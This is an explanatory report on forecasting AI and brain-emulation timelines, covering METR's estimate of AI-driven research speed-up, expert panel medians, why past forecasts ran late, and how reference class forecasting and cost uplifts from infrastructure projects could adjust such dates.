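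They took it to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Under the fastest of their own models, less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Either the model or the measurement may be wrong. If the true speed-up is 1.3, the low figure that METR allowed for, and AI is responsible for 80% of it, AI has made progress only about 1.2 times as fast (1.3^0.8). That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

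Lifland and colleagues' full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7, gives a median of February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of them use data from Anthropic in some form, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

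### Medians twenty years apart

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published median dates for AGI that were more than twenty years later. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round of its expert panel that ran from April 20 to May 11. The institute defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

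The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but a date of 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' overall 50% date from 2050 to about 2057, based on a straight line between their 2050 and 2065 figures.

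*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave very different forecasts for three milestones that people might all call AGI. The forecast date can therefore depend heavily on how AGI is defined.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | "Advanced AI" that passes a set of specific tests | 50% by 2060 |
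| Superforecasters, 2022 | Cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally large transformation | 13% by 2070 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | World output more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year | 3.75% by 2070 |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
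| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts therefore differ partly because they are about different things. AI research is one occupation, and much of it is writing code and running experiments that a computer can check, while the panel's milestone includes judges, therapists and head teachers. The panel also allowed for any delay from regulation or war, whereas Lifland and colleagues assumed that nobody would deliberately slow the work down.

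But the last row of the table shows that definitions can't explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance that AI will beat the top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The panel's definition of AGI requires less capability than that, yet the panel's experts give AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039 (80% of 25%). The definition's other requirements, such as commercial release and a limit on cost, might add a few years. Most of the remaining difference comes from disagreement about whether AI that can do AI research will quickly learn to do everything else.

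The survey's timing also matters, because the panel answered six months before METR published its estimate. The panel's short-range forecasts were already becoming outdated while people filled in the survey. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

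### Why recent forecasts ran late

One proposal is that forecasters counted a single problem as several. In 2022, it looked as if solving competition mathematics, answering questions about a novel and passing a law exam might each need their own method. Developers then made progress on all three by training larger language models on more text, and later by rewarding the models for correct answers. As in the earlier example of three unsolved parts, a forecaster who wrongly assumes that each part needs its own discovery will give a date that is much too late.

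The tournament results fit this well. General language models produced the surprises in mathematics, factual knowledge and reading. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad with systems built for mathematics. A year later, it and OpenAI reached gold with general language models. The forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture, where a better language model was little direct help, were too early, as were the earlier survey dates for robots folding laundry.

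Todd's main error on mathematics is further evidence. He expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need an original idea. But AI reached 94% on FrontierMath and solved a famous open problem in the same month. If original ideas had required a separate discovery, FrontierMath scores could have risen that high without AI solving any such problem.

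This explanation works less well for forecasts made in 2025. By then everyone on the panel knew that one kind of model could do many things, but most still underestimated how fast it would improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) presents strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months and was now doubling about every three and a half. In a year the first rate multiplies it by 3.3 and the second by nearly 11. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the two trends.

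Underestimated investment is a strong alternative explanation for the 2022 errors. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* records that the tournament asked how much companies would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the superforecasters' predictions about the growth of training compute had already proved wrong. A forecaster who understood the technology perfectly could still have predicted progress too late by underestimating how much companies would spend on it.

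Investment is a weaker explanation for the past year, at least at Anthropic, where METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It is also hard to separate from generality. Companies were willing to spend billions on training one model partly because it could be useful for thousands of jobs. If each job had needed its own discovery, the same money would probably have bought much less.

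The choice of benchmarks may exaggerate the errors. Developers try to improve on well-known tests, and people who write forecasting questions tend to pick tests that current models fail but later ones might pass. Forecasters may therefore be asked unusually often about the areas where progress is fastest. But they also underestimated revenue, which is not a benchmark, and the Navier–Stokes problem was not designed to test AI. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The errors are largest for tasks with checkable answers and smallest for the economy as a whole, so benchmark choice probably explains some of the pattern.

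People also misjudge the pace of progress when they extend percentage scores in a straight line. Suppose a model's score rises from 5% to 10% in a year. Adding five points a year gives 30% four years later. But scores often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor each year. In this example the odds went from 1:19 to 1:9, and four more years at the same rate give a score of 69%. Todd made roughly this mistake, and says his forecasts improved after he corrected it at the end of 2025.

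Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September. Some experts told Alexander that they didn't see a problem, and these errors may be mostly bad luck, which even good forecasters sometimes have. The many missed forecasts come from only a few separate surprises, such as the success of general language models after 2022 and the arrival of reasoning models two years later. Two or three errors in the same direction are not strong evidence that the next one will be too.

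AI's own contribution to research may be another such surprise. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. If METR is right, that changed within months, and forecasters who extended the older trend would have underestimated progress, however carefully they had measured that trend.

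### From benchmarks to distant milestones

A benchmark score is good evidence of how a model will do on similar tasks, and in mathematics it has been better evidence than most people expected. A proof is either valid or not, so developers can give a model millions of practice problems and reward it for right answers. A head teacher's decisions are harder to grade because there is no set of right answers to check them against, and their effects may take years to appear. Success on FrontierMath is therefore better evidence that a model could settle an open conjecture than that it could run a school.

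Even for software, the connection is loose. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the time-horizon tasks as unrealistic and the human timings as based on a small, biased sample. Most jobs also require a success rate above 80%. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of completing all five is 33%. A model that corrects its own errors can do much better, which is one reason experts disagree about how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a programmer.

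Evidence from inside the companies is more directly relevant to the milestone that Lifland and colleagues are forecasting. METR's evaluators found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". A doubling of speed with humans still in charge is consistent with full automation in 2027, but also with the last few tasks taking much longer to automate, as happened with self-driving cars.

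A good short-range record also doesn't identify the people to trust about distant dates. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. The next group of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

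## How far past records should change a timeline

A good record on short-range questions doesn't show whose long-range dates to trust, but forecasters can correct those dates by checking how similar forecasts turned out. Kahneman and Tversky proposed this in the 1970s as a remedy for the planning fallacy, and Flyvbjerg later turned it into an official procedure called reference class forecasting.

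### From a school curriculum to an official uplift

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the story of a team of academics and teachers, including Kahneman, who were writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. When the members wrote down how long they still needed, their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Despite knowing this, the expert had just written down a short estimate too. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

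The official version does the same thing with data. Consultants first used it in October 2004 to review the budget for a tram line in Edinburgh.

1. Choose a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics but similar to the new one. For the tram, this was 46 railways, metros and tram lines.
2. Find the distribution of their overruns. Half had gone over budget by 40% or less, and 80% by 57% or less.
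3. Place the new project in that distribution. Without evidence that its planners are unusually good or bad at estimating, assume it is typical.
4. Add an uplift that matches the risk the funder will accept. The tram's basic estimate was £255 million. Adding 40% gives £357 million, with an even chance of an overrun, and adding 57% gives £400 million, with a one-in-five chance.

The tram's promoter had added only 25%, for a total of about £320 million. The city later merged part of the line into a different route, so nobody can check which figure was closest.

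### Whether the uplifts improved estimates

The British government made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003, and its transport guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, requires planners to raise their cost estimates by percentages drawn from similar projects. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that costs exceeded estimates by an average of 38% before the change and by 5% in 39 transport projects approved after it.

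Projects didn't necessarily become cheaper, because Park measured the later overruns against budgets that already allowed for optimism, and a larger budget is easier to keep to. The earlier figure also covers public procurement in general, and Park left out cancelled projects. Individual estimates were still poor, with final costs ranging from 58% below budget to 176% above it. The uplifts seem to have corrected the average without making single forecasts much more precise, as happened with the students who used past experience to predict when they would finish a computer exercise.

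Park also compared Britain with the United States, where planners did not use the method. In Britain 62% of projects stayed within budget, compared with 53% of 68 American projects, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the American budgets were supposed to be sufficient 70% of the time and the British ones only 50%, so the British planners judged their uncertainty better. For British railways, the government's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that estimates with uplifts and contingencies rose by only 7% on average across the planning stages.

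Planners who already estimate well have less to gain from adjusting for past records. Chapman found that Swedish road projects typically went over budget by only 2.7%, so an uplift based on roads worldwide would make their budgets less accurate. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, reports mostly favourable results but also describes a large Danish project where the method didn't help. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method screened out some dams that would have lost money and some that would have been worth building.

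Most of this evidence concerns costs. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, gives figures for schedules. Among 133 railways, the median schedule overrun was 20%, and 80% of projects overran by 61% or less, counting from the final decision to build. Counting from one planning stage earlier, the median is still 20%, but the 61% rises to 78%. The earlier-stage figures deserve less trust because the rise is exactly 17 percentage points for railways, roads, bridges and tunnels, and buildings, so the analysts probably applied one correction to all of them instead of measuring each type.

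### Choosing the class

Once the class is chosen, the method is mostly arithmetic, so anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the class that produces it. Schons expects the first convincing emulation of a human brain in the late 2040s. If that means 2048, the forecast is for 22 years after 2026, and precedents from earlier in the report give very different corrections to it.

| Class or precedent | Actual wait divided by planned wait | Corrected date |
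|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | 0.8 | 2044 |
| Railways (median) | 1.2 | 2052 |
| Military aircraft and missiles of the 1950s (average) | 1.5 | 2059 |
| NASA programmes that started at TRL 4 (average) | 1.8 | 2065 |
| Fusion demonstration plant | At least 2.3 | 2077 or later |

Someone could make a case for any of these, although two of the five are single projects rather than classes. A narrower class doesn't solve the problem. Cantarelli and colleagues describe research in which matching projects on more features made the corrections more accurate but less reliable, because fewer cases remained.

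An unsolved problem may not belong to any known class of past projects. Flyvbjerg thinks reference class forecasting helps most when an organisation is new to a kind of project but the technology is familiar, and he concedes that a class is harder to find for unfamiliar technology. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so one group of researchers proposed comparing one with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. But to choose those projects, they would have to judge how novel a fusion plant is, which is much of what a forecaster wants to know. Sandberg had the same difficulty with the neuroscience of brain emulation.

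Leaving out unfinished projects makes the corrected date too early. Suppose the finishing times of the curriculum teams that finished were spread evenly between seven and ten years. Their median would be 8.5 years, but because 40% of teams never finished, it would take 9.5 years for half of all teams to finish. If more than half had given up, that point would never come. Sponsors can also defeat the method by submitting a lower first estimate because they know that officials will raise it. Cantarelli and colleagues found this risk in several papers.

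### The argument over the "outside view"

"Outside view" began as another name for reference class forecasting. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, complained that people now used it for almost anything, including trend lines, deference to experts, hunches about base rates and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction. Experiments support using reference classes for some tasks, and he thought people were treating that as support for methods nobody had tested. Someone who says "things take longer than people expect, so I'll double it" is using an intuition about bias rather than a reference class. Kokotajlo wanted people to drop the phrase and name the method they were using.

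One commenter doubted that new words would help, because people would just call their favourite comparison a "reference class". The commenter suggested treating a comparison as only an analogy if the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. Another commenter defended the term as a useful name for statistical reasoning that doesn't model causes, and thought most intellectuals did too little of it. This commenter added that people in forecasting tournaments also have to choose among many possible classes and seem to manage.

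Success in forecasting tournaments is weak evidence that someone can predict dates decades away, since most tournament questions close within a year or so. By the first commenter's test, human brain emulation has no reference class, so the corrections in the table are only analogies. The corrections can still show that a date is sensitive to assumptions, but they can't justify choosing 2065 over 2052.

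### Two opposite lessons

Some people conclude from the record that any date that depends on a discovery should move later. They can point to delays in weapons programs that relied on immature technology, the missed deadline for fusion ignition, and Markram's failed prediction of a simulated human brain within ten years. Others conclude that AI dates should not be moved back by the same amount, because solar costs fell and AI test scores rose faster than experts expected. Both arguments assume that a field's remaining problems resemble the ones it has already solved.

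| | Human brain emulation | AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved | Inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure; how synapses change over hours and weeks | Possibly long, unsupervised work with no answers to check against |
| Alternative routes | Several for mapping, few for learning how synapses change | Larger training runs, better methods, AI that does AI research |
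| Measurable progress | Cost per neuron and recording capacity, but no standard test of success | Many tests of code and mathematics, few for jobs like running a school |

The discount is well justified for the rules of synaptic change, where nobody has a method or a trend to extrapolate. It is hard to justify for mapping, where AI-based tracing and expansion microscopy offer separate ways to cut costs. For AI, the argument against a discount is convincing for code and mathematics but weaker for the full milestone, which requires AI to do every occupation, including those hardest to automate. Self-driving cars showed how long the last part of a job can take.

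The two dates are also different kinds of estimate. Schons's date assumes that every stage goes well, so it resembles the basic planning estimates to which officials add uplifts. The 2026 panel's date of 2050 is a median, in which the experts should already have allowed for delays. Adding a railway's overrun to it would count the delays twice. Cantarelli and colleagues quote critics of uplifts who call this "a contingency on a contingency".

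### A human brain emulation by the late 2040s

The following calculation is an illustration of the method, not a forecast. It needs four assumptions:

- The planned date is 2048, or 22 years away.
- Mapping and computing are known work, and they slip like a railway. The median overrun is 20%, the 80th percentile is 61%, and a lognormal curve (a bell curve for ratios) runs through both.
- The missing rules for neurons and synapses count as a single discovery, whose chance follows the rule for long-unsolved problems, *t*/(*T* + *t*).
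- An emulation needs both parts, and they are independent.

The known work then has a 30% chance of being ready by 2048. Counting from the publication of the worm's connectome in 1986, researchers have failed for 40 years, so the discovery has a 22/62 (35%) chance of being made by 2048. Multiplying the two gives 11%. The last column of the table adds a 20% chance, also invented, that nobody ever succeeds.

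| Failure counted from | Chance by 2048 | 50% date | 50% date with a 20% chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986, when the worm's connectome appeared | 11% | 2072 | 2093 |
| 2011, when Dalrymple began modelling the worm | 18% | 2059 | 2065 |

The 50% date shifts by 13 years or more depending on when the search is taken to have begun, and there is no objective way to choose that starting point. Comparing work on this scale to a railway and treating the missing rules as one discovery both favor an earlier date. Assuming that the mapping and the neuroscience are independent favors a later one, because better maps would probably help with the neuroscience. The exact dates therefore mean little, but in every version the late 2040s are much less likely than not. Schons's own margin of 20 to 50 extra years supports a similar conclusion.

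### A broad AI milestone around 2050

The panel's dates assume that the milestone comes this century. The most relevant record for adjusting them is the 2016 survey of AI researchers. For the seven of its milestones listed earlier, the median wait was about three-quarters as long as forecast. Folding laundry, one of the slowest, has taken at least one and a half times as long as forecast. The next table, also an illustration, multiplies the panel's waits, counted from 2026, by these two figures.

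| Assumption | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel is right | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Waits will be 0.75 times as long | 2036 | 2044 | 2055 |
| Waits will be 1.5 times as long | 2046 | 2062 | 2085 |
| Either error is equally likely | 2039 | 2051 | 2071 |
| As above, but with a one-in-three chance that AI research speeds up enough to reach the milestone by 2035 | Before 2035 | 2039 | 2059 |

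The seven milestones are not a random sample, and a different group from the 2026 panel forecast them. Levermore found that rescaling every wait made the survey's forecasts worse. This favours the row that allows for errors in both directions, which leaves the median almost unchanged and widens the range.

The last row moves the median by twelve years, more than the record of old forecasts can justify in either direction. Its one-in-three chance is a guess about current events. But there is some reason to consider it, because METR published its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic after the panel answered. Some research also supports starting from a record and then updating it with evidence about the case at hand. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a simulation in which combining a reference class with a model of the project gave smaller errors than using either alone.

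### If AI does the emulation research

The dates for brain emulation and human-level AI can't be adjusted separately, because AI may solve parts of emulation and has already made tracing neurons much cheaper. Emulation research has almost no effect on AI's date in return. By one rough estimate, spending $100 million on it would bring human-level AI forward by about a day.

To see why Schons expects little help from AI, suppose handling tissue takes half of a 22-year schedule and AI can't speed it up. If AI made everything else ten times as fast, the project would still take about 12 years. Making everything else a hundred times as fast would save only about one more year. Speeding up two stages tenfold each also doesn't make the whole project a hundred times as fast.

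A 2026 estimate that assumes human-level AI arrives tomorrow is far shorter, at a minimum of about six months if everything works the first time and, more realistically, over a year. Even with such AI, neurons grown for experiments need months to mature, and researchers would want to test the process on a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. Scanning that brain in one year would take roughly 16,000 microscopes and more than a thousand people to process the tissue.

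Both accounts treat physical work as the limit. They differ mainly on how much of it can be done in parallel, and the shorter timeline also assumes that superintelligent AI removes nearly every other delay. It is better read as a lower limit than as a forecast, because nobody knows how many measurements it would take to learn the rules of synaptic change. By the same estimate, a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. The panel's milestone also leaves out physical work, so AI could reach it and still need people, or much better robots, to slice and stain the tissue.

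Another invented example shows how much the link matters. Counting from 1986, the calculation for emulation gives a 35% chance by 2060. Suppose that figure holds only if AI has not reached the panel's milestone by 2050, and that the chance rises to 70% if it has. If AI has a 50% chance of getting there by 2050, the overall chance of emulation by 2060 is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 35% = 52.5%

The 50% date for emulation has moved from 2072 to about 2060. Raising AI's chance to 70% raises emulation's to about 60%. Someone who moves only the AI date earlier after good news is inconsistent, unless they share Schons's doubts about the physical work. Bad news, such as a war or a chip shortage, could also delay both.

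### Preparing for a wide range

A single date is a poor guide to when people should be ready, because being late and being early rarely cost the same. Suppose each year of being unprepared after the milestone costs *L*, and each year of being ready too soon costs *E*. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the expected saving exceeds the expected loss, which is true until the chance that the milestone has arrived reaches

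*E* / (*E* + *L*)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, people should be ready by the date by which the technology has a 10% chance of arriving. In the harsher version of the emulation example, without the chance of "never", that date is about 2048. Schons's date may be far too early as a median but still about the right year to have laws on emulated people in place. For the panel's AI milestone, the 10% date is in the early 2030s. Widening a range around the same median moves the 10% date earlier, so more uncertainty can be a reason to prepare sooner.

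British transport officials use similar reasoning when they choose an uplift. A funder with many projects can accept an even chance of an overrun on each, because savings on some can cover overruns on others. A city building a single metro can't offset an overrun this way, so it needs a larger reserve. But contractors may spend a large reserve simply because it is there. Similarly, preparing too early for a technology can waste effort if it turns out differently than expected.

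In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call their AI timelines highly uncertain but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore concentrate on safety measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods, and they start work on them before there is clear evidence of the dangerous abilities. This leaves less attention for approaches that might offer stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time.

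People could put off the most expensive preparations for emulation until someone emulates a mouse. On Schons's dates, that would leave a decade or more before the first human emulation. If human-level AI comes first, that gap could shrink to months.
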